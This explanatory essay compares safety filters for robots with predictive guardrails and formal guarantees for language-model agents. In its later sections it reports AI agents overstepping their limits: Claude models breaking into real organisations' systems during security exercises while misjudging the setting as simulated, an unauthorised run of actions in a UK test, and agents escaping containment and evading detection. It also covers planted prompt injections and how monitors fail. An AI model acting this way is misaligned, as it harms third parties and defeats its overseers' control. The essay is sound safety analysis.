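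Emergency braking has stayed in use despite the complaints. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), 20 manufacturers have met a voluntary commitment to fit it to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds sold in the United States. The F-16's ground collision system has also stayed in service. Its design rules give not disturbing the pilot priority over preventing a crash.

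### Less caution without less safety

Some conservatism comes from a poor description of the safe set, and can be reduced without relaxing the constraints. In a pendulum simulation by Wabersich and colleagues, the switching filter used an ellipse that covers 17% of the allowed set, based on the figures they give. Under a linear approximation of the pendulum, the largest safe set is about half of the allowed set, so the switching filter forbade roughly two-thirds of the safe states. The reachability filter allowed nearly all of those states, and the pendulum still met every constraint.

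Using a learned model better can have the same effect. Examples are the drone that Dubied and colleagues let learn in flight and LatentCBF's gradual corrections in the bag-lifting test.

More data cannot remove a margin that covers real variation. If the cart's rails are sometimes wet, p + v²/3 ≤ 10 is the right safe set on wet days, no matter how many stops the engineers record. A moisture sensor would let the filter use the larger set on dry days, but the cart's safety would then depend on the sensor.

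## Experiments with predictive guardrails on language-model agents

Since 2025, researchers have built safety filters for language-model agents that shop online, operate a computer or do simulated household tasks. The model reads a goal and the results of its earlier actions, then issues a *tool call*, a request to another program, for example to delete a file or place an order. Researchers call a filter that predicts the consequences of these calls a *predictive guardrail*. These guardrails made agents safer in tests run by the guardrails' developers. In a broader comparison in November 2026, the benefit varied with the agent and the task, and part of it did not depend on the predictions being right.

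### From a braking cart to a shopping basket

The agent cannot observe the whole state of the world, so the history of its observations and actions serves as the state. Each tool call is an action. A language model or a smaller trained network predicts the action's consequences, and a rule then allows the action, blocks it or sends it back for revision.

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) follows control theory most closely. It defines failure by what happens in the world rather than by what the agent writes. In one of its tasks, a shopping agent may remove up to five items from a basket before checkout, and the total must not exceed $50. Suppose the basket holds five $20 items and five $9 items. Removing the five $20 items leaves a total of $45. If the agent removes a $9 item first, the basket leaves the safe set, because the lowest total the agent can reach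 with its four remaining removals is $56.

Most guardrails for language models can only block an action. Pandya and colleagues point out that blocking is not always safe, since an agent that stops steering a moving car may crash. Their guardrail, ReGuard, therefore includes a fallback controller.

### A filter trained on outcomes

ReGuard is a language model with about a billion parameters. Pandya and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning in a simulator, with the same kind of reachability equation that latent safety filters for robots use. ReGuard learns a safety value for each possible reply and uses the reply with the highest value as the fallback.

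In the main test, ReGuard received a written description of a car's position and chose whether to steer left, steer right or go straight. The car moved at constant speed, so it could not stop. When ReGuard did all the steering, the car reached the goal in 77% of runs. With GPT-5, which was not trained on the task and used minimal reasoning, the car reached the goal in 40% of runs. With a controller trained on the exact position and heading, it did so in 85%.

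ReGuard was less reliable as a monitor. It correctly classified 99% of the actions from which its fallback could keep the car safe, but only 56% of those from which the fallback could not. Pandya and colleagues attribute the missed cases to ReGuard overestimating its ability to recover.

They also used ReGuard to protect three other language models steering the car, and it gave all three the highest success rate of any guardrail tested. A classifier trained to spot immediate collisions had fewer failures, but only because the simulation ended whenever it blocked an action. Adding a trained fallback to that classifier hardly helped, because it often intervened too late for the car to turn away.

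The other two tests are weaker evidence. In the first, ReGuard kept seven of eight baskets within budget, compared with five for the same model before training, but GPT-4o also kept seven within budget without that training. In the second, ReGuard advised a simulated driver and raised the success rate from 45% to 64%. Its prompt already contained the correct steering choice, so the test measured its ability to persuade the driver more than its ability to predict outcomes.

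Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee of safety. Their method also needs a simulator that reliably reports harm, and many agent tasks have no such simulator.

### Predictions from a prompted language model

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEPRED*, rely instead on what large language models already know about computers. Their guardrail works as follows:

1. A language model turns safety documents into a list of rules.
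2. Before each action, a language model predicts the immediate change on the screen and the long-term effect on the task.
3. It lists the rules that the action would break, which gives a risk score.
4. If the score is above 0.7, the guardrail blocks the action and explains why. The agent then revises its action and its plan.

The long-term prediction is a single overall judgement, because Chen and colleagues consider step-by-step simulation unreliable for this purpose. In one case, the guardrail predicted that the agent would type the word "password" at an administrator prompt. After the warning, the agent waited for the user to enter the real password.

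Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with a GPT-4o agent on two benchmarks. On OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks, the agent followed the rules in 99% of tasks, up from 87%, and completed 35%, up from 22%. On WASP, where attackers plant instructions in web pages, rule-following rose from 55% to 98% and completion from 63% to 98%. A guardrail that assessed only the current situation reached 93% rule-following on both benchmarks. With SafePred, the agent used nearly twice as many tokens (the units of text a language model processes) and took three times as long to run on OS-Harm.

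The evidence that SafePred prevents delayed harm is much weaker. Chen and colleagues identified 44 OS-Harm tasks with delayed risks, such as insecure code that causes trouble later. The agent obeyed the rules in 41 of them without a guardrail and in all 44 with SafePred. A general safety prompt also achieved 44, but the agent then completed only one task. Chen and colleagues report that the agent completed 35% of these tasks with SafePred, but that is the rate for the whole benchmark, and no whole number of tasks out of 44 gives 35%. Their other figures imply that it completed 11, compared with 10 without a guardrail. Almost all of the improvement in completion therefore came from tasks with immediate risks, such as instructions planted in a document.

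They also trained a smaller predictor, which reached 94% rule-following on OS-Harm. Its training examples came from the same benchmark, so this result is weak evidence of how it would perform on unfamiliar tasks.

### A small world model for agents

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a compact latent world model on recorded agent runs. A language model converts each piece of text into 2,560 numbers, and a small recurrent network uses them to update a latent state and predict the next one. The guardrail uses that prediction to calculate one score for immediate harm and another for risk that builds up over several steps. Each decision takes about 25 milliseconds, compared with 7 to 19 seconds for SafePred in the same tests.

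DreamGuard sets its alarm thresholds by conformal prediction on safe runs. As with UNISafe, this limits false alarms but not missed harm.

On held-out runs from its training benchmark, DreamGuard caught 96% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 4% of safe ones. The percentages suggest that there were only 27 runs of each kind. On three other benchmarks, with the same thresholds, it caught 74% to 77% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 10% to 29% of safe ones.

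One comparison supports the use of prediction. When Lin and colleagues scored the current latent state instead of the predicted one, the guardrail caught about as many unsafe runs on one benchmark, but false alarms rose from 10% to 25%. It is less clear how far ahead DreamGuard can detect danger. On its training benchmark, it intervened before the first harmful step in 96% of unsafe runs, by an average of 3.6 steps. But in Lin and colleagues' example of gradual risk, the score fell to 0.007 just before the harmful step and jumped to 0.92 when the agent proposed it.

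DreamGuard was also tested live with a GPT-5.1 agent on 48 dangerous and 52 harmless cases. The agent stayed safe in 35 of the dangerous cases with DreamGuard and in 9 without any guardrail. It completed its task in 47 of the harmless cases with DreamGuard and in 49 without a guardrail. With TS-Guard, which mainly checks the proposed action without predicting later ones, the agent stayed safe in 32 dangerous cases, three fewer than with DreamGuard, and completed its task in 47 harmless ones.

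In *JANUS* (2026), Xiong and colleagues trained a guardrail jointly to predict risks and judge actions. They report that it reduced successful attacks on four benchmarks, with little effect on harmless tasks.

### Separating prediction from blocking

Blocking actions can make an agent safer even when the predictions behind the blocks are poor. To study the two effects separately, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared three arrangements:

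- **No prediction.** The agent acts on its own judgement.
- **Optional prediction.** The agent may ask a predictor about an action and may ignore the answer.
- **Enforced prediction.** A guardrail checks each eligible action, blocks it if the predicted risk is too high, and checks the agent's revised action again.

Zhao and colleagues usually used the agent's own language model as the predictor, with a prompt in the style of SafePred. They used two benchmarks. HarnessAudit contains digital workflows with rules about tools, files and private information, and scores rule adherence and task completion from 0 to 100. IS-Bench contains simulated household tasks, and its "safe success" score is the share of runs in which the agent reached the goal and passed the benchmark's safety checks.

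| Agent | Workflow adherence: none / optional / enforced | Workflow completion: none / enforced | Household safe success: none / enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 82.4 | 23.0% / 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 | 20.4% / 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 77.3 | 28.3% / 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 85.2 | 27.5% / 26.0% |

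In the workflows, enforced prediction improved adherence for all four agents by 3 to 10 points, but completion fell noticeably for two of them. In the household tasks, safe success rose for Gemini and fell for the other three.

Some of these differences may be chance. GPT-5.6-Terra never used the optional predictor in the household tasks, yet its safe success rate was 22.0% with the predictor available and 27.5% without it. A gap of five or six points can therefore occur even when the agent receives no predictions. Gemini's gain of almost 13 points is much larger than that, but GLM's loss of 7 points is only slightly larger.

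Enforced prediction multiplied token use by 6.3 in the workflows and by about 3.2 in the household tasks, because the predictor reread the rules and the history at each check and the agent had to revise its blocked actions.

Optional prediction lowered adherence for two agents. Qwen's score also fell when Zhao and colleagues replaced its predictor with Gemini or DeepSeek, so poor predictions by Qwen do not explain the drop. In the workflows, agents consulted the predictor in 25% to 47% of runs and changed their next action after about nine in ten consultations, but at most 20% of the recorded corrections turned an unsafe action into a safe one. Some agents also treated a low risk score as permission to act. In one run, an agent filed a compliance report after the predictor found no risk, and the benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule.

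### How far ahead the predictors could see

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven predictors on recorded runs, predicting up to six actions ahead in the workflows and three in the household tasks. Accuracy often stayed high while the predictors missed many risky actions, which can happen because most actions are harmless. If 10 of 100 actions are risky, a predictor that flags two of them and raises no false alarms is 92% accurate.

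Several models detected a much smaller share of risky actions after the first step, though the rate fell comparatively little for Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate agents' environments. The later steps were also a harder task, because the predictor had to predict the agent's next action as well as its consequences. A reachability filter doesn't need to predict that action, because it checks whether any safe continuation exists.

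### Gains with corrupted predictions

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues kept enforcing the guardrail but replaced its explanations with irrelevant text. Qwen's adherence rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while its completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. GLM's adherence also rose and its completion fell, but both measures fell for Gemini.

The result shows only that some agents could follow the rules better without a meaningful explanation. The predictions may still have been useful, because the irrelevant text replaced the explanation but the guardrail kept the predictor's original judgement of whether the action was risky.

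A stronger test reversed the predictor's judgement, so that the guardrail tended to block actions the predictor considered safe and allow those it considered risky. Qwen's adherence rose to 90.1, but its completion fell to 13.7. Gemini scored 100 for adherence and 4.7 for completion. An agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules, so higher adherence alone is not evidence that the guardrail predicts risk accurately.

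Zhao and colleagues then replaced the prediction with the real outcome by running each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment. Adherence stayed about the same for Qwen and GLM, but Gemini's rose from 72.2 to 82.4. Knowing the next state exactly is not always enough, because a state can show no violation and still lead to one, like the cart at 6 m and 5 m/s that has not yet hit the wall.

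In one simulated household run, an agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip, but the simulator did not allow that, so the agent had no working fallback. The agent proposed pouring again, and this time the predictor gave a risk score of 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7. The guardrail allowed the action although the strip was still on, and the run failed its safety check.

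### Why the studies disagree

Zhao and colleagues tested general-purpose language models with prompts, so their results apply most directly to SafePred. They did not test ReGuard, which was trained on simulated outcomes, or DreamGuard, which was trained on labelled runs. Training may improve predictions, but DreamGuard's false alarms on new benchmarks suggest that the improvement does not fully transfer to them.

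The benchmarks also test different abilities. On WASP, an agent does well by ignoring planted instructions, which a second model can often recognise without looking far ahead. The household tasks require precautions that depend on the objects in the room. SafePred's GPT-4o agent initially obeyed the rules in 55% of WASP tasks, which left much room for improvement.

Differences in measurement also matter. Chen and colleagues count the tasks in which the agent obeyed the rules, including those where it would have done so anyway, while Lin and colleagues count how many dangerous cases end safely. In their live test, SafePred kept the agent safe in only 20 of 48 dangerous cases (42%) and let it do its job in 35 of 52 harmless ones. The gap between 42% and the 98% or 99% in SafePred's own tests is too large to ignore, even though Lin and colleagues were testing a competitor's system and may not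 have found its best settings.

### What a proof would need

None of these guardrails has a proved safe set, a bound on its prediction error or a fallback that provably works.

A stronger guarantee is possible for a narrow task. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, describe the agent's situation with a short list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether it can write files. They use logs to estimate how often each type of tool call leads from one combination of facts to another. They then calculate the highest risk of irreversible harm consistent with the logs and forbid actions until that risk is below a chosen limit. The guarantee holds with a chosen confidence for any language model behind the filter.

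The allowance for limited data can be large. Suppose a tool call has two possible outcomes, one of them harmful, and the logs contain 1,000 uses, all harmless. For a system with 100 combinations of situation and action and 95% confidence overall, the formula still allows a 6.4% chance of harm per use. Reducing this to 0.64% takes 100,000 harmless uses.

In a test on a simulated file system, the filter prevented every unsafe outcome in 1,050 runs with seven controllers, six of them built on language models. The proof assumes that the listed facts include everything that affects what happens next, that the engineers know every possible outcome of each tool call, and that the agent can always stop safely and hand over to a person.

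## Which conditions behind the guarantees hold for general agents

Baheri and Wei's proof for an agent in a file system rests on much the same kinds of assumptions as the proofs for carts and drones. Extending such proofs to general agents takes an argument with five premises:

1. The agent can observe the state of the world well enough to judge its actions.
2. Its designers can write harm down as a set of states to avoid.
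3. The error of its world model has a known bound.
4. A fallback can keep the agent out of harm from every state it enters.
5. Every action the agent takes has to meet the constraint.

If all five conditions hold and the agent starts in a safe state, the induction proof of safety for the cart also applies to an agent that shops online. Most of the conditions roughly hold for a robot arm in a factory cell, but each is harder to satisfy for an agent with internet access.

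### LeCun's case for safety by construction

LeCun argues that an agent that plans under guardrail costs is controllable because of how it is built. In a July 2025 conversation transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he said that such a system "can do nothing else but accomplish this objective subject to the guardrails". But a language model's prompt specifies the objective only weakly, because the prompt's effect depends on the model's training. LeCun (2024) describes the aim as safety "by design, not by fine-tuning".

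A planner evaluates its guardrail costs for every plan it considers, however the user phrased the request, and engineers can inspect those costs. This is an advantage over a language model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, which comes from training and which a cleverly worded prompt can get around.

The fixed rule still depends on learned parts. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a hard-wired cost for immediate harm and a trainable critic that predicts its future values. Nobody can persuade the agent to ignore the hard-wired cost, but a harmful plan will look acceptable if the critic wrongly predicts that it will cause no harm later. The safety values that robots learn can fail in the same way.

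In the 2025 conversation, LeCun called designing the guardrails "not a solved problem", though a feasible one, and put the chance of an AI system harming people at about the chance that one's next jetliner will blow up. The moderator, Nicholas Thompson, objected that aviation is among the most regulated industries, while AI is hardly regulated. LeCun replied that AI for medical diagnosis or driving assistance also has to pass tests and get official approval. By October 2026 he had attached a condition to the comparison. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI development is safer than building jets if proper safety standards are in place. The comparison makes safe AI seem achievable, but it is weak evidence about agents today because jet engineers work with well-understood dynamics and have decades of operating records.

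### Observing the state

Sensors in a robot arm's joints measure its position to a fraction of a degree. Cameras are less reliable, but the arm works in one room. The state that matters to an internet agent includes the contents of other people's computers, what a customer has agreed to, and whether a website is genuine.

When observation is incomplete, control engineers require an action to be safe in every state consistent with the sensor readings. If a cart's position is known to within half a metre, this rules out using half a metre of track. The same requirement can restrict a general agent much more. If the agent is about to delete a folder and cannot tell whether another copy exists, the filter has to forbid the deletion, because it would be harmful if there were no other copy. Many useful actions do damage in some possible state, so the filter would have to forbid those too.

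The agent can often find out more before acting, for instance by searching the backup server. In software, it can also check some facts exactly, such as whether two files are identical, whereas a camera provides only estimates. The premise is therefore most plausible inside a computer system that the agent's operator controls, and least plausible where the outcome depends on people or on someone else's machines.

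### Writing harm down

Some limits on a robot arm are easy to write as numbers, such as a maximum force or a zone the gripper must not enter. Others, such as not spilling the sweets in the tests by Nakamura and colleagues, need labelled examples. A general agent also has some limits that are easy to write as numbers, such as a bank balance that must not fall below zero.

Many harms depend on permission. Transferring €200 from a customer's account is theft if the customer didn't ask for it, but the resulting balances are the same either way. A designer can add the customer's approval to the state to distinguish the two cases, just as the shield for the hot-water tank tracks when the valve last moved. Safe sets can accommodate nearly any rule of this kind, but someone has to think of the rule and find a way to observe what it depends on.

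With a learned world model, a classifier trained on labelled cases would have to recognise approval in the latent state, and it is least reliable for kinds of harm nobody has labelled.

A rule about outcomes also needs a baseline to compare them with. An agent that manages a hospital's supplies cannot prevent every shortage, so a rule against shortages would forbid all its plans. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann suggests limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what it would have been if the system had done nothing. That makes the rule usable, but it requires predicting what would happen without the agent, and somebody must still decide how much added risk is acceptable.

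### Bounding the model's error

Engineers can load a robot arm with different weights and measure how far it strays from its predicted path. The resulting error bound holds as long as the conditions stay the same. An internet agent deals with people who respond to what it does, and some of them want it to fail. A worst-case bound would have to allow for a seller who never delivers and a web page written to mislead the agent, so a safety filter that enforced it would block most purchases.

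*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a guardrail that does not use such a bound. The guardrail is a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own. It would form many theories that could explain the available data, weigh them by plausibility, and estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes harm. It would block the action if the estimate exceeded a threshold.

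Suppose an agent wants to run a clean-up script. A theory with 99% of the weight predicts that the script removes only temporary files, and one with 1% predicts that it also deletes the customer records. The estimated probability of harm is 1%, so a threshold of 0.1% blocks the script. A trial run on a copy could then rule out the second theory. A planner that used only the most likely theory would have run the script without a trial.

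Separating the guardrail from the agent also helps because an agent with the goal of finishing its task may interpret the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, while a predictor without goals has no such reason to bias its estimate. But if the theory about the customer records is missing from the set, the estimated risk is zero and the script runs. An agent that searches for plans with low estimated risk will also tend to find ones whose risk the guardrail underestimates, just as planners tend to find errors in a world model. Even if every estimate is right, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day at the 0.1% threshold could cause one harmful outcome a day on average without the guardrail blocking any action.

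The proposal also needs a definition of harm and something safe to do once the guardrail has blocked an action.

### Stopping halfway through a task

Stopping is a good fallback for the cart and usually for an arm, though not if the arm is pressing on someone's hand.

Many agent tasks can also be stopped safely. If an agent is comparing prices or drafting a letter, its operator can switch it off at any time and lose only the work. But stopping can cause harm when a task passes through a bad intermediate state. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's 10,000 open orders to a new database. It has switched off the old system and copied 6,000 orders when the filter rejects its next action. If it stops there, the shop cannot process the other 4,000.

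Software engineers have several ways to provide a fallback in such cases:

- **Rollback.** A database can treat a group of changes as one transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. If the agent fails halfway, the database restores the earlier state. This requires all the changes to be in systems that support it.
- **Compensation.** When the steps involve different companies, each step gets a second action that offsets it, such as a refund for a payment. Compensation is rarely perfect. A cancelled hotel room may cost a fee, and a customer who has read a mistaken email cannot unread it.
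- **Reordering.** The agent keeps the old database running until it has checked the new one. Steps that nothing can reverse come last.

A filter that checked before each action that the fallback would still work, as in model predictive shielding, would have blocked the agent from switching off the shop's old system until the copy was complete. The agent could then have stopped at any point during the copying.

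An agent can leave the safe set by waiting, even when it has made no mistake. Suppose it has reserved a flight that it can cancel for free until 18:00, and it must not leave its user with a ticket for a trip that falls through. At 17:00 it is in the safe set because it can still cancel, but if it does nothing, it leaves the set at 18:00. The filter has to trigger the cancellation early enough to allow for a slow website, and it needs permission to cancel.

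Designers often name a human as the fallback. This works if the person is available and the situation stays stable until they have understood it. Uber relied on the operator of its test car in Tempe for emergency braking, but the operator was looking away from the road. Similarly, an agent's supervisor may be asleep when the flight's deadline passes.

The fallback premise can therefore hold for a general agent, but only task by task. Stopping is an adequate fallback for the research and drafting, but a purchase or a database migration needs one that someone has designed and tested. The only protection against an action that cannot be undone, such as publishing a secret, is to refuse it.

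### Checking every action

A robot arm moves only through its motors, so a filter between the controller and the motors receives every command. An internet agent can write a program and run it. The filter then receives one action, "run this program", though the program may send thousands of requests over the next week. To check that action, the filter would have to predict what the program does, and no method can do that for every program.

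The usual response is to have the operating system apply the agent's restrictions to every program the agent starts, so that none can open a forbidden file or network connection. This restores the premise if the agent cannot alter or bypass the operating system's controls, but the break-ins of 2026 make that doubtful.

### The simulation that was connected to the internet

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. The task in each exercise was to retrieve secret information from a target in a fictional scenario. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. No prompt specified which systems the model was allowed to enter.

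In the most serious case, the state estimate was wrong. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. When Anthropic showed the same pieces of evidence one at a time to separate copies of the model, without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. So the observations were good enough, but the model's interpretation of them was biased towards continuing the task. The fault on Qantas Flight 72 was different, because the sensor readings themselves were false and the errors were unrelated to where the aircraft was going.

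This kind of error would also defeat a guardrail cost. If a planner penalises breaking into real systems, but its state wrongly records the situation as a simulation, it applies no penalty to the break-in.

Correcting the state might not have been enough, because any constraint Mythos 5 had learned in training was too weak to outweigh the task. Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, then let the model continue from there. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but did not meaningfully change its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

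In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 had no written list of permitted systems. It correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had no working fallback. It was unable to abort its task, and then broke into outside systems. Anthropic has examined this case in less depth.

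There is little sign that the models mispredicted the effects of their actions. Mythos 5 noted several times that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. A tighter bound on model error would not have helped here or with the Cruise robotaxi.

### Leaky sandboxes or disobedient agents

LeCun blames the year's break-ins on the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as calling the incidents "totally preventable" and the agents as "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". By contrast, Bengio said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that agents from leading companies had acted "against instructions", escaped containment and tried to avoid detection.

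The four Claude cases fit LeCun's account better in some respects. Anthropic also believes that proper isolation would have prevented them, and it found no attempt at concealment. The models kept to their assigned exercises, and their instructions set no limits to disobey. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic's first account, treated three of the cases as closer to operational failures. Anthropic revised that view after finding the biased reasoning, and now regards secure infrastructure as only one of several necessary layers.

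Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Because the access was deliberate, these actions are harder to blame on a leak. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, broke out of an environment meant to be isolated. A better sandbox might have held them, but safety would then depend on the sandbox being stronger than the agent. In *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026), Bengio argues that if capabilities keep growing and alignment remains unsolved, some AI systems will almost certainly get through the defences. An agent might also avoid the technical barriers by persuading a person to act for it.

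None of these incidents tests the design that LeCun proposes, because the agents were language models without guardrail costs. LeCun has used the incidents to argue for a different design. According to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026), LeCun said in Seoul that fine-tuning alone can hardly constrain a language model. He said that future objective-driven systems could check safety constraints before acting, but conceded that this is not a simple task. The Mythos 5 case supports his point about fine-tuning, and also shows that such a check must not rely on the agent's own account of where it is.

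Anthropic's tests of its monitors support the same conclusion. A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. The company's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught these behaviours. The classifiers that screen one of its public models for cyberattacks also caught them reliably, and would have blocked all three incidents first reported.

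### Guaranteed safe AI and the British programme

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) calls for a proof instead of a monitor's judgement. Its framework has a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier, which produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification in that world model. A barrier function for the cart is a small example of such a certificate.

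Critics object that the certificate covers only the model. Andrew Dickson argues in his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the threats people worry about most, such as engineered diseases, involve physical systems too complex to model and measure with the precision a proof needs. Supporters can answer that the world model may include uncertainty, so the certificate gives an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of certainty. This helps with known uncertainties, but the limit is valid only if the model includes the way the harm actually happens.

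The main attempt to put the framework into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could run systems such as power grids under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

The programme has since dropped a strand that would have trained specialised AI for the work. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that Dalrymple, then the director, stopped it because general models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the needed skills anyway. The strand's £18 million went to a wider set of software tools for modelling and proof. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* adds that a planned second round of projects on physical systems will not go ahead, and that the demonstrations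 will concentrate on cybersecurity. In the revised plan of May 2026, Nora Ammann, now the director, judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to a discovery that the guarantees are impossible. That progress helps with one part of the plan, because AI can search for a proof and a small trusted program can check it, but it helps less with the rest. As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people have to understand and audit. The programme has also not yet demonstrated a guarantee for a general agent acting in the open world.

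### Guarantees for a limited interface

Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall, a component that decides which messages may pass between two networks. It suits the five premises well because it observes each message completely, its rule is a list of permitted messages, and its fallback is to drop the message. It does not need to predict what people will do with the contents.

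Designers can treat an agent's permissions the same way. Suppose a shopping agent may spend at most €500. The filter stores the total S the agent has committed so far, and approves a payment x only if S + x ≤ 500. It then adds x to S. Since S starts at zero and grows only through approved payments, it can never exceed 500. This proof requires no world model and holds for any agent, including a hostile one.

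Small errors can still break the guarantee. Suppose two copies of the agent have committed €420 between them, and each requests a €60 payment at the same moment. If the filter checks both requests before updating the total, both pass and the agents spend €540. To prevent this, the filter has to reserve the money as part of the check. A subscription of €30 a month keeps charging without further requests, so the filter must count the full commitment. The agent must also have no way to pay except through the filter.

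Permissions that are harmless separately can be harmful together. An agent allowed to read customer records and email strangers can leak the records. Adding to the state whether the agent has read a private record solves this, because the filter can then block outgoing email for the rest of the session. However, the agent then cannot reply to a customer whose file it has just read, which is the same kind of conservatism that keeps the cart off part of its track.

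The security industry is showing interest in limits of this kind. Sabin (2026) reports in *Forget the sandbox* that companies are looking beyond traditional sandboxes. The article quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, calling for "limits we can test".

These guarantees are narrow. The cap limits how much money the user can lose, but the agent could spend €50 on something dangerous, or persuade an employee with a larger budget to buy it. The more an agent can do through its permitted actions, the less we can infer about the consequences from a proof about the interface. The proof also applies only to the system as its designers described it. In the four Claude incidents, a rule that blocked all outside connections would have been simple to state and verify, but someone would still have had to check that the rule was in force during the exercise.
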